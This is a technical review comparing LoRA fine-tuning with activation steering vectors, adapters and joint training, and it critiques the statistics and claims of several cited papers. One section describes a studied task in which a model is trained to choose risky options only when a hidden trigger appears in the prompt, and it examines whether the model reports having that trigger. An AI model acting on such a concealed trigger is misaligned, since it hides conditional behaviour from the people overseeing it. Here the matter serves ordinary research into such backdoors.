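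This measurement uses the absolute value of cosine similarity, so it ignores both the size and the sign of the shift a LoRA adds. A LoRA that adds 3v at one token and −v at the next would get a perfect score. The result shows that the LoRAs act as if they had rank 1, but not that they add the same shift at every token.

A stricter test is to take the LoRA out and put a constant in its place. Wang and colleagues call the replacement a natural steering vector. To extract one, they take the shifts Δ₁ to Δ₂₀ that the LoRA adds at the last 20 tokens of a training example. They scale each shift to length 1 and average them to get a direction u. (Alternatively, they use the first principal component of the shifts.) The strength is the average length of the shifts along u, so the vector is

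v = [ (1/20) Σ (Δᵢ · u) ] u

On the function 3x + 2, natural vectors in early layers could match the LoRA's test accuracy, but their results varied more and were worse overall. A constant vector taken from one prompt therefore reproduces much of what the LoRA learned, but not reliably all of it.

Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the LoRAs on every task described so far. But Wang and colleagues chose where to add them: only at the codename's tokens for the function and city tasks, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task. A LoRA has to learn where to act.

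The trained vectors were also far from unique. An obvious candidate for the city task is the average activation on the real name minus the activation on the codename. This difference vector works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to the corresponding difference vectors. Retraining from a different random start also gave a vector with low similarity to the first. Two interventions can therefore have the same effect on behaviour while pointing in different directions, so a low cosine similarity between a LoRA's shift and a known steering vector is weak evidence that they do different things.

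Some vectors have a readable meaning. Wang and colleagues multiplied them by the matrix that scores tokens, a technique called the logit lens. For the model trained to be safe, the highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but those for the Tokyo vector made no sense.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

A fourth task requires the model to choose risky options when the prompt contains a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same trained vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still got almost all held-out examples right, although a constant vector seems unsuited to a task where the correct choice depends on the prompt.

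They propose that the vector changes the last token's queries so that attention picks out the trigger and copies information from it that pushes the answer towards risk. Without the trigger, there is nothing to copy. When they replaced the last token's queries in all layers with those of the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary, but it suggests that the frozen layers downstream can make the vector's effect depend on the trigger.

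The task also failed to serve its purpose, which was to test whether the model would report having a trigger. Both the LoRAs and the vectors scored below the unmodified model, so the results can't show whether LoRAs learn self-knowledge that vectors cannot.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The LoRAs shifted the Trafalgar passage in the same direction as the training examples, even though the passage was unrelated to them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the average difference as a steering vector made the models write text resembling the fine-tuning data.

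Such a trace may be a sign of overfitting. When every training example concerns one subject, training doesn't penalize a model for shifting towards that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues suspect this, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Overfitting may also explain the nearly parallel shifts that Wang and colleagues measured, since their training sets were just as narrow. A LoRA trained on varied data is under more pressure to learn when to stay inactive, so a constant vector may be a worse replacement for it.

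### A as conditions and B as directions

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) studied the input-dependent part of a LoRA in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. They trained rank-4 LoRAs on summaries with inserted errors, using a temporary classifier attached to a middle or late layer to predict whether each token was correct or part of an error. After training, they discarded the classifier, merged the LoRA and let the model write summaries as usual. On 11 datasets unlike the training data, an automatic checker gave Qwen3 8B an average factuality score of 0.873 with this method, compared with 0.851 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

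To explain why training on a classification task improves writing, Huang and colleagues interpret the LoRA as conditional steering, in which A sets the strength of each push and B sets its direction. In their account, A detects whether the current token looks factual, and B pushes the activation towards or away from factual text depending on the result.

They tested how well A's readings separate correct tokens from errors, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct token scores higher than a randomly chosen error (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over layers and modules in Qwen3 8B, AUROC was 0.75 for their method, 0.63 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.63 for DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and 0.61 for a version of their method with one label per summary. Their method also produced the most factual summaries on new data. But it is the only one trained to separate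 tokens, and the other three scores are too close together to show much about how separation relates to factuality.

To test the B matrix, Huang and colleagues took the average difference between correct tokens and errors, passed it through B, and added the result to the activations at a strength λ. As λ went from negative to positive, factuality rose to a peak and then fell, much as it does with an ordinary steering vector. Factuality hardly changed with the LoRA from supervised fine-tuning, but it did change with the LoRAs from DPO and from summary-level labels, even though their A matrices separated tokens poorly. This suggests that training can find a useful direction without learning when to apply it.

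With randomly assigned labels, the method did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, as expected if A has to learn to recognise errors. But Qwen3 8B still improved on the unmodified model, so part of its gain must come from something other than learning to recognise errors. The steering experiment adds B's direction on top of the merged LoRA, so it does not show how well a constant vector would do alone. Huang and colleagues have better evidence that how strongly a LoRA shifts the activations can carry information about the token, which a fixed vector would lose.

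### Reinforcement learning with one vector per layer

Training steering vectors and LoRAs separately on the same task lets us compare them without having to extract a good vector from a LoRA. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues did this in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem and gets a reward for each one whose boxed answer is correct. They compared full fine-tuning, rank-4 LoRAs, and a constant vector added to the output of each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 vectors, or about 131,000 parameters.

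The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained and tested on the same dataset, either GSM8K (school word problems) or MATH (competition problems).

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
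| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

In every row, the vectors recover about 80% or more of the gain from full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues also tested each model on the dataset it was not trained on. LoRA beats the vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations, and its average lead across all 16 is 2.2 points. Sinii and colleagues claim that LoRA always closes the gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning, but it often scores one to three points below full fine-tuning.

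They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning that the original model could already do. This conclusion depends on their working assumption that a steering vector can amplify features but not create them. The near-zero scores of untrained models may also understate their ability. A model whose score rises from 0.6% to 73.8% after learning one vector per layer probably already knew a good deal of arithmetic but rarely put its answer in the required box. If so, part of the gain is a change of format, which a constant vector can easily learn.

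### Vectors, LoRA and ReFT under one objective

Mathematics has a single correct answer. For open-ended text, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* compares vectors, rank-4 LoRAs and rank-4 LoReFT using the RePS objective. Each training example has a prompt x, an answer y_c that includes a concept, and an answer y that does not. With the intervention switched on, RePS computes

Δ₊ = (β₊ / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x)

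where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight β₊ is at least 1, and grows when the unmodified model finds y_c unlikely compared with y. A second quantity, Δ₋, swaps the two answers and removes the vector's direction from the activation. For LoRA and LoReFT, which have no single direction to remove, the second case uses a negative strength instead. The loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ is the logistic function, so training rewards the concept when the intervention is on and its absence when the intervention is reversed. Training also varies the steering strength at random, which makes the result less sensitive to tuning.

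The scores below are for steering towards AxBench concepts, on the same three criteria and 0-to-2 scale that Xu and colleagues used to test SPLIT. The two smaller models each have two sets of 500 concepts, each from a different layer.

| Model | Vector | LoRA | LoReFT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.731 |
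| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 | 1.072 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 | 1.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 | 1.547 |

LoRA beats the vector on the 2B model and loses clearly on the two largest. From 9B upwards, simply asking for the concept in the prompt works better than any of the three. (The instructions for that baseline came from another language model and could include examples.)

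A LoRA can learn to act much like a constant vector, so a large deficit suggests that training did not find a good solution, rather than that vectors become inherently better than LoRAs as models grow. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* acknowledges that a wider search over training settings might raise the scores of LoRA and LoReFT. Xu and colleagues' results with RePS on the 9B model support this, since their LoRA did slightly better than their vector. LoReFT may also be handicapped because it edits only the tokens of the prompt. The Gemma 3 models could write up to 768 tokens, compared with 128 for Gemma 2, so the effect of editing the prompt may have faded by the end of the answer.

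### Post-block steering against LoRA and full fine-tuning

Unlike a constant vector, the post-block adapter of Adila and colleagues responds to the input. Their detailed results are mixed, although they state in the abstract that it consistently outperforms LoRA. The results cover six tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), Winogrande, ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K, AQuA (algebra) and ListOps (nested operations on lists of numbers). The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for the three smaller models.

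| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | Post-block, rank 8 | Post-block, rank 1 | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 |

On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA beats post-block steering by about 1.7 points. On Gemma, post-block steering has the better average, but LoRA wins four of the six tasks. LoRA's average is lower only because of ListOps, where it scores 12.2 points below full fine-tuning with a standard deviation of 9.3 across five runs. Some of those runs must have gone badly wrong, which is a real drawback of the LoRA setup but weak evidence about what a LoRA can represent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, neither method is consistently better. Post-block steering beats full fine-tuning by more on ListOps (1.9 points to LoRA's 0.4), while LoRA beats it by more on Winogrande (2.4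 points to steering's 0.8).

A post-block adapter can perform about as well as a LoRA while using roughly a tenth of the parameters. ReFT, with as many parameters as the post-block adapter, trailed full fine-tuning by 2.8 to 10.9 points.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to constant vectors. One trained vector per layer comes within five points of full fine-tuning on average, and within two on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap is much larger on some tasks. On BoolQ with Gemma, the vectors lose 9.1 points, while a rank-1 adapter, which also pushes in one direction per layer but varies the strength, loses only 0.2, so varying the strength made nearly all the difference there. ListOps with Qwen seems to need several directions, since the vectors lose 11.8 points and the rank-1 adapter 13.5, while the rank-8 adapter loses 3.1.

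Adila and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, using about 52,000 examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-corrected win rates were 11.5% for full fine-tuning, 11.3% for non-linear post-block steering, 11.0% for linear post-block steering, and 10.5% for rank-8 LoRA. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so these differences could be noise. LoRA fell to 9.6% at rank 16, even though a rank-16 LoRA can represent everything a rank-8 one can, which again suggests that the training settings caused the drop.

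The advantage over LoRA is clearest in reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from 10.2% to 81.5% with LoRA and to 84.7% with the non-linear post-block adapter, averaged over three random seeds with a spread below one point. As in the experiments by Sinii and colleagues, the very low starting score suggests that some of the improvement came from learning to finish the answer in the expected form and length.

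### Image models and the problem of new content

The most thorough test of constant vectors used transformers that generate images or video by gradually removing noise, not language models. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took eight public models that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to draw legible text or to please human judges. They then added constant vectors to each original model and trained the vectors to imitate the improved model's output, without using any reward.

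The steering vectors are the same for every prompt and every token of a given type, though they can differ between early and late generation steps. They recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the LoRA's reward gain on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they have 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they imitate. A LoRA with as few parameters as the vectors did no better than them on most of the models and worse on one.

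Averaging gave much weaker vectors than training. When Meral and colleagues used the mean difference between the two models' activations, they recovered 12% of the gain for composing objects, 21.5% for text and between 59% and 79% for the rest. For text, nearly all the benefit of the trained vectors came from the part perpendicular to the average. If language models behave similarly, a constant shift could achieve more than the natural steering vectors of Wang and colleagues, which are also averages.

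One vector can make a model draw different words for different prompts because it changes how the image part of the model uses the prompt, and the prompt supplies the words. Meral and colleagues traced this effect through attention. When they made the image tokens attend to the text tokens as the unsteered model would have produced them, only 20.5% of the gain in drawing text remained. A constant vector also worked through attention in the trigger task in Gemma.

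The vectors did less well when fine-tuning had taught the model something new. For LoRAs that teach an image model the face of a fictional person, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness across six people. For four public LoRAs of other subjects, they recovered 73% to 95%. A LoRA of the same size did better here. A constant vector can apparently make a model use what it already knows, but it is less able to store the details of a face the model has never seen.

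The language-model experiments mostly test the easier case, where the model already has the relevant knowledge. Gemma, for example, had learned about Tokyo before researchers renamed it City 12345. Wang and colleagues propose that both LoRAs and vectors work by steering towards representations that already exist. A harder test would be to train both on the geography of an invented city, for which the model has no existing representation.

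## Training a LoRA and an activation adapter at the same time

The experiments so far trained either a LoRA or a steering method and compared the two. In joint adaptation, Adila and colleagues train both at once, on the same examples and with the same loss. The adapter takes the post-block output h of each layer and turns it into

h + W₂ φ(W₁ h)

W₁ and W₂ work like A and B in a LoRA, but they act on the residual stream itself. φ can be a non-linear function such as SiLU, or it can be omitted, which makes the adapter linear.

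### What the two parts can express together

Let x be the residual stream as it enters the MLP, and F(x) the MLP's hidden vector just before its last matrix, W_down. Leaving out the rescaling, the layer's output is x + W_down F(x). Now add an update ΔW to W_down and a linear adapter, whose two matrices multiply to S = W₂W₁. The output becomes

(I + S) (x + (W_down + ΔW) F(x))

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. According to Proposition 4.1, this expression can equal almost any linear combination of the entries of x and F(x). Fine-tuning alone (S = 0) and steering alone (ΔW = 0) each rule out many of those combinations.

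A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose W_down is 1 and F is ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The original layer computes x + ReLU(x), which has slope 1 to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. Fine-tuning W_down to a gives x + a ReLU(x), which changes the right slope but leaves the left one at 1. Steering gives b(x + ReLU(x)), which changes both slopes but keeps the right one at twice the left. Doing both gives b(x + a ReLU(x)), whose slopes can take any values as long as the left one isn't zero.

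The absolute value of x, for example, has slopes −1 and 1, so neither method can produce it alone, but the two together can. Fine-tuning changes the weight on ReLU(x) from 1 to −2, which gives slopes of 1 and −1, and the adapter multiplies the result by −1.

The general proof takes the same two steps. If the target is Px + QF(x), where P and Q are matrices, the adapter has to satisfy I + S = P to get the right multiple of x. The weight update then has to satisfy W_down + ΔW = P⁻¹Q, so that multiplying by P gives Q. This works for every invertible P, hence "almost any" combination. (The proof as printed has (P − I)⁻¹ in place of P⁻¹. This looks like a slip, and correcting it leaves the proposition intact.)

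The skip connection carries x past the MLP unchanged, so an ordinary LoRA on the MLP has no matrix through which to rescale x. A linear adapter adds one, which is why *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the ReFT kind as a LoRA on the identity. But the post-block adapter acts on the sum of x and the MLP's output, F(x), so it rescales both. The LoRA then corrects F(x)'s share of the sum.

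The proposition allows S and ΔW to be any matrices, whereas the experiments use adapters of rank 64 and LoRAs of rank 8, which can reach only a small part of those combinations. The proposition also holds F fixed, but a LoRA on W_gate or W_up changes F, and later layers can recombine terms that an earlier layer could only change together. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that even a single adapter can treat x and W_down F(x) differently if they point in different directions, though they add that this might take matrices with very large entries. The two parts therefore do differ within one layer, but the proposition doesn't estimate how much accuracy a whole model could gain from that difference.

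### Why plain joint training gains little

In practice, simply training both parts together barely beat training one of them, Adila and colleagues report. They explain this with Proposition 4.2, which concerns the first steps of training, when S and ΔW are still close to zero. Multiplying out the layer's output gives approximately

x + W_down F(x) + S (x + W_down F(x)) + ΔW F(x)

This leaves out S ΔW F(x), the adapter's effect on the LoRA's own output, because it is a product of two small matrices.

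Now take a batch of tokens and put one token in each column. Let Y hold the layer's original outputs, x + W_down F(x), let F hold the hidden vectors, and let R hold the errors, meaning the target outputs minus the current ones. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its gradient at the start of training is −RYᵀ for S and −RFᵀ for ΔW. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first changes are

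S ∝ RYᵀ and ΔW ∝ RFᵀ

Each product is a sum over tokens. A token with error r, layer output y and hidden vector f contributes r yᵀ to the first sum and r fᵀ to the second. The matrix r yᵀ maps an input to r scaled by the input's dot product with y. The adapter therefore responds to y and the LoRA to f, but both shift the output along the same errors.

The left singular vectors of a matrix are the directions in which it can change the output, ordered by strength. If almost all the errors lie along one direction, that direction will be the leading left singular vector of both RYᵀ and RFᵀ. But the two leading vectors can also differ. Suppose two tokens have errors in different directions. If the first token has by far the larger y and the second has by far the larger f, the adapter starts by correcting the first token's error and the LoRA starts by correcting the second's.

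Whether the two parts overlap is therefore a question for measurement. Adila and colleagues trained a Llama model on Winogrande and compared the top 50 singular vectors of the two products at three layers. The grid of inner products was nearly diagonal, which means that the strongest direction of one product matched the strongest of the other, the second matched the second, and so on. (The caption calls these right singular vectors and the text calls them left ones. It must be the left ones, because the right singular vectors of the two products have different lengths and have no inner product.)

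The argument also applies to language models, which train on a loss over tokens rather than on squared errors in a layer's output. For any loss, r becomes the direction in which moving the post-block output would reduce the loss fastest. At the start, this direction is the same for the adapter and for W_down, because the adapter does not yet change anything between them. Splitting ΔW into B and A also makes little difference, because B starts at zero and its first step is proportional to RFᵀAᵀ, whose columns are again combinations of the errors.

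Adila and colleagues conclude that the two parts approximate the same update, and that the model would correct more of its errors if they worked in different subspaces. But the two parts can push in the same direction and still make different changes. In the absolute-value example, both act along the only available axis, and the combination works because they respond to different things. They would be redundant only if they also responded to the same tokens in similar proportions, which Proposition 4.2 does not establish.

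### The orthogonality constraint

To keep the two parts apart, Adila and colleagues force the adapter to push only in directions that the LoRA cannot use. The procedure has two steps:

1. From the current B, compute V, a matrix whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of B.
2. Replace W₂ with (I − VVᵀ)W₂.

The second step subtracts VVᵀW₂, the part of W₂ that lies in the LoRA's output space. For example, in a stream with three entries, a rank-1 LoRA might have B = (3, 4, 0) and a rank-1 adapter might have W₂ = (2, 1, 2). Dividing B by its length, 5, gives V = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The inner product of V and W₂ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the step subtracts 2V = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The new W₂ is (0.8, −0.6, 2), and its inner product with B is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, as required.

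The projection weakens the adapter somewhat, here reducing the length of W₂ from 3 to about 2.24. The experiments pair a rank-8 LoRA with a rank-64 adapter, so projecting against one B matrix can remove at most 8 of the adapter's 64 dimensions.

Adila and colleagues do not specify when or how often they apply the projection. Projecting once before training would have no effect, because B is then zero and has no directions to avoid. Projecting once later would not be enough either, because B keeps changing. If the next training step changed B in the example to (3, 4, 1), its inner product with the projected W₂ would be 2, and the two would overlap again. The projection is probably applied after every optimiser step or each time the model uses W₂. Either way, the LoRA has priority, because it can use any direction and the projection then removes that direction from the adapter.

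It is also unclear which B the constraint refers to. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Adila and Cooper, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, describes the LoRA baseline as an adapter on every linear module. That gives each layer seven B matrices, of which only those for W_O and W_down write to the residual stream. The B matrices of W_gate and W_up have as many rows as the MLP's hidden vector, so W₂ can't meaningfully be perpendicular to them. The constraint most likely refers to the B of W_down, since the paper's similarity test uses the LoRA's effect on the MLP's output.

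The constraint also fits poorly with Proposition 4.1. In one dimension, the projection would set the adapter to zero whenever B was nonzero, and the layer could no longer compute the absolute value. With more dimensions, there is a partial workaround. The LoRA can write a small copy of F(x) into an unused direction, and the adapter can read that copy and add a large multiple of it where the target requires it. But the copy stays in the stream, because the constraint prevents the adapter from writing in that direction to erase it. The experiments with the constraint are therefore a better test of the argument about redundancy than of the argument about expressive power.

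### How similar the two shifts are after training

The singular vectors describe the start of training. Adila and colleagues also tested the finished models, using Llama 3.2 1B and 100 random prompts from Winogrande. At each layer they computed the adapter's shift and the LoRA's shift, which they measured as the difference in the MLP's output with and without the LoRA. The cosine similarity of the two shifts was high without the constraint and very small with it.

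The high similarity supports the claim that the two parts do related work on this task, because nothing in the set-up forces the similarity to be high. The low similarity is much weaker evidence. The projection makes the adapter's shift perpendicular to anything the LoRA adds through the B matrix in question, so a value near zero mainly confirms that the code works.

A small similarity could also mean that the projection had left the adapter with no effect. To check, Adila and colleagues measure the 2-norm of W₂, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and find values between 0.8 and 1.4 depending on the layer. The adapter therefore keeps a substantial output matrix, although the size of its shift also depends on W₁ and h. A more direct test would be to switch off the adapter and the LoRA separately in the finished model and measure the drop in accuracy each time.

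### Results on three tasks

Adila and colleagues compared joint adaptation with LoRA alone and the adapter alone on three models and three tasks. They chose rank 64 for the adapter so that it would have roughly as many parameters as the rank-8 LoRA. They also tested a rank-16 LoRA alone, which has about as many parameters as the adapter and rank-8 LoRA combined. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

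| Model and task | LoRA, rank 8 | Adapter, rank 64 | Joint, no constraint | Joint, orthogonal | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters trained | 0.45% | 0.34% | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 31.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BoolQ | 84.7 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Winogrande | 57.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
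| Gemma 3 1B, GSM8K | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BoolQ | 84.7 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Winogrande | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 37.6 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, BoolQ | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, Winogrande | 84.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

The main claim is that joint adaptation with the constraint beats either method alone by up to 3.8%. That figure comes from BoolQ with Llama, where the constrained model scores 88.5 and the rank-8 LoRA scores 84.7. The adapter alone scores 86.2, so the gain over the better single method is 2.3 points. Joint training without the constraint and the rank-16 LoRA both score 88.4 on the same task, so nearly all of the 3.8 points seem to come from having more trainable parameters, and the constraint adds 0.1 points.

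Across the nine cases in the table, the constrained model beats the better of its two components in six and loses in three, with an average gain of about 0.6 points. But it has nearly twice as many trainable parameters as the rank-8 LoRA, so it is fairer to compare it with the rank-16 LoRA, which is slightly larger than the two components combined. Against the rank-16 LoRA, the constrained model wins five cases by 0.1 to 0.6 points, ties one, and loses three by 0.1, 0.9 and 5.0 points. Its average is 0.4 points lower, entirely because of the 5.0-point loss on Winogrande with Llama.

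Adila and colleagues emphasise that the constrained model can surpass full fine-tuning, which it does in six of nine cases, with one tie and two losses. The rank-16 LoRA has the same record, so this is not an advantage of training in both spaces.

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The constrained model's largest gain over the rank-16 LoRA is 0.6 points on GSM8K with Gemma, or about eight of the 1,320 test problems. On BoolQ, it beats the rank-16 LoRA by 0.1 points with Llama and 0.4 with Qwen, but its standard deviation between runs is about 0.5 points for both. On Winogrande with Qwen, it leads by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.3.

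The one large loss is uncertain too. On Winogrande with Llama, the standard deviation is 4.0 points for the constrained model and 4.9 for the rank-8 LoRA. Adila and colleagues report only one set of LoRA standard deviations for this experiment, and it matches the rank-8 runs. If the rank-16 LoRA varies about as much, and each score is an average over five runs as in their main comparison, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the 5.0-point gap is less than two standard errors. Winogrande with Gemma is uninformative because every method scores between 50.8% and 51.8% on two-option questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

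Joint training with the constraint scores higher than joint training without it in seven of nine cases, the same in one and lower in one, with an average gain of 0.7 points. If the constraint had no effect and the cases were independent, the constrained model would score higher in at least seven of the eight untied cases about 3.5% of the time. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, though each gain on BoolQ and Winogrande is small relative to the variation between runs.

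The results also partly support the redundancy argument. Without the constraint, joint training scores lower than the better of its two components in six of nine cases, which would be surprising if the two parts were learning usefully different things. GSM8K with Gemma, the example that Adila and colleagues give, is not one of the six, since joint training scores 22.8 there and the rank-8 LoRA scores 22.6. BoolQ with Llama is a clear exception to the redundancy argument, with unconstrained joint training beating both components by more than two points. The similarity test covers only Winogrande, so it can't show whether the two parts overlapped less on BoolQ.

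The learning rate, as well as redundancy, could explain the weak joint training. The joint runs appear to use a single rate for both parts, although the paper searches higher rates for adapters than for LoRAs when it trains them separately. One part may therefore have learned too fast or too slowly. It is also unclear which rates the joint runs used, because the values listed for Gemma and Qwen are identical to those listed for the adapter alone, and three of the six are not among the five rates that the paper gives for its joint-training search.

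The choice of adapter may also have held joint training back. On Winogrande with Llama, the rank-64 adapter scored 52.4, while the rank-8 adapter in the main comparison scored 60.1, beating the constrained joint model with about a twentieth of its parameters. Across the nine cases, the larger adapter beats the smaller one only on Winogrande with Qwen. Combining a rank-8 LoRA with a rank-8 adapter would have used fewer parameters and might have worked better. Another useful control would project W₂ away from a random subspace of the same size as the LoRA's. If that helped just as much, the benefit would not come from avoiding the LoRA's subspace.

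Adila and colleagues suggest that weights and activations play complementary roles in tasks that need reasoning, perhaps with one retrieving knowledge and the other carrying out the procedure, and that the two are redundant on Winogrande. They did not measure either role, and the scores only loosely fit this explanation. The constrained model improves on its better component by as much on Winogrande with Llama as on BoolQ, and on GSM8K with Llama it scores lower than both components.

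These numbers come from the preprint. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Adila and colleagues still state that joint adaptation "often surpasses" either method alone, but they report a larger gap between post-block steering and full fine-tuning. "Often" is fair for the rank-8 LoRA and the rank-64 adapter, but the table does not establish that joint adaptation outperforms a larger LoRA with the same total number of parameters.

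### Training the two parts in sequence

There is little independent evidence on joint adaptation, and the most similar study trains the two parts one after the other. In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) first trained a rank-8 LoRA on Llama 2 7B Chat and merged it into the weights. He then froze the merged model and trained a rank-4 LoReFT intervention at layer 15 on the same data, the BoolQ training set of 9,427 examples.

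| Method | LoRA epochs | LoReFT epochs | Accuracy on BoolQ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT only | 0 | 20 | 83.36% | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA only | 20 | 0 | 85.05% | 6 h 52 min |
| LoRA, then LoReFT | 3 | 3 | 85.17% | 1 h 23 min |
| LoRA, then LoReFT | 20 | 20 | 85.47% | 9 h 11 min |

Hill describes a "profound synergistic effect" because six epochs of combined training beat 20 epochs of either method. But the combination beat LoRA by 0.12 points, or about four of the 3,270 test questions. The comparison also lacks a LoRA trained for only three epochs. Training one would take about an hour at the speed of the longer run, and it might score as well as the combination or better, since 20 passes over a small dataset can easily cause overfitting. The combination saves time by training for fewer epochs, which is also possible with a LoRA alone. Comparing the 20-epoch combination with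 the 20-epoch LoRA is cleaner, because the training length is the same and only LoReFT is added. That gain is 0.42 points, or about 14 questions.

Given Proposition 4.2, sequential training has one advantage. When the adapter starts to learn, the LoRA has already corrected the errors it could, so R contains only the remaining errors and the adapter's first step points towards them without any projection. The drawback is that the LoRA can no longer adjust to the adapter. It has to do so in the absolute-value example, because the right weight on ReLU(x) depends on the adapter's later change of sign. Neither Hill nor Adila and colleagues compare sequential with simultaneous training on the same model and budget.

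## Using interpretable activation features to place and route LoRA updates

In joint adaptation, the LoRA and the activation adapter both act on every token, and neither controls the other. Some researchers instead use activations to control the weight update, for example by choosing which LoRA acts on a token or the directions in which a LoRA is initialized. Most of these designs use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to represent activations as combinations of dictionary entries, usually called features.

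### Choosing a LoRA for each token

A developer who wants one model to cover several domains can train a LoRA for each and add a router, a small component that assigns tokens to these specialists. In *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026 workshop), Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho write that routers usually take the dense activation as input, where overlapping domains are hard to separate. Their router uses SAE features instead. They train the SAEs on the base model's activations, freeze them, and use the features both to choose among specialists and to set the effective rank, the number of a LoRA's directions that act on the current token.

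To see how this could work, take the token "integral" in a mathematics question (the features and numbers here are invented). The frozen SAE turns the token's activation into 40 active features out of 16,000, the strongest of which responds to calculus. From these features, the router selects the mathematics specialist and sets its rank to 12 out of a possible 16. The layer then computes

W x + s · Σ bᵢ (aᵢ · x), for i = 1 to 12

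where bᵢ is a column of the specialist's B and aᵢ a row of its A. At the next token, "of", few mathematical features are active, so the router might keep the specialist but lower the rank to 2. The activation therefore affects the update twice, through the router and through A, which already makes any LoRA's shift depend on its input.

Ferreira and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on five domains. Average scores rose by 0.016 to 0.052 for instruction following and by 0.017 to 0.023 for general knowledge. On harder reasoning tests, including GSM8K, the larger models gained little or got worse. These changes are all relative to the base models, so they don't show that routing beats an ordinary LoRA trained on the same data.

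To test whether the SAE signal matters, Ferreira and colleagues replaced, randomised, shuffled or inverted it, which lowered scores in the target domain by 33.6% to 65.6%. Removing the variable rank but keeping the SAE routing lowered scores by only 11.8%, so the choice of specialist seems to matter more than the rank. They conclude that the main bottleneck in routed adaptation is the representation that controls the adapters, not the adapters' capacity.

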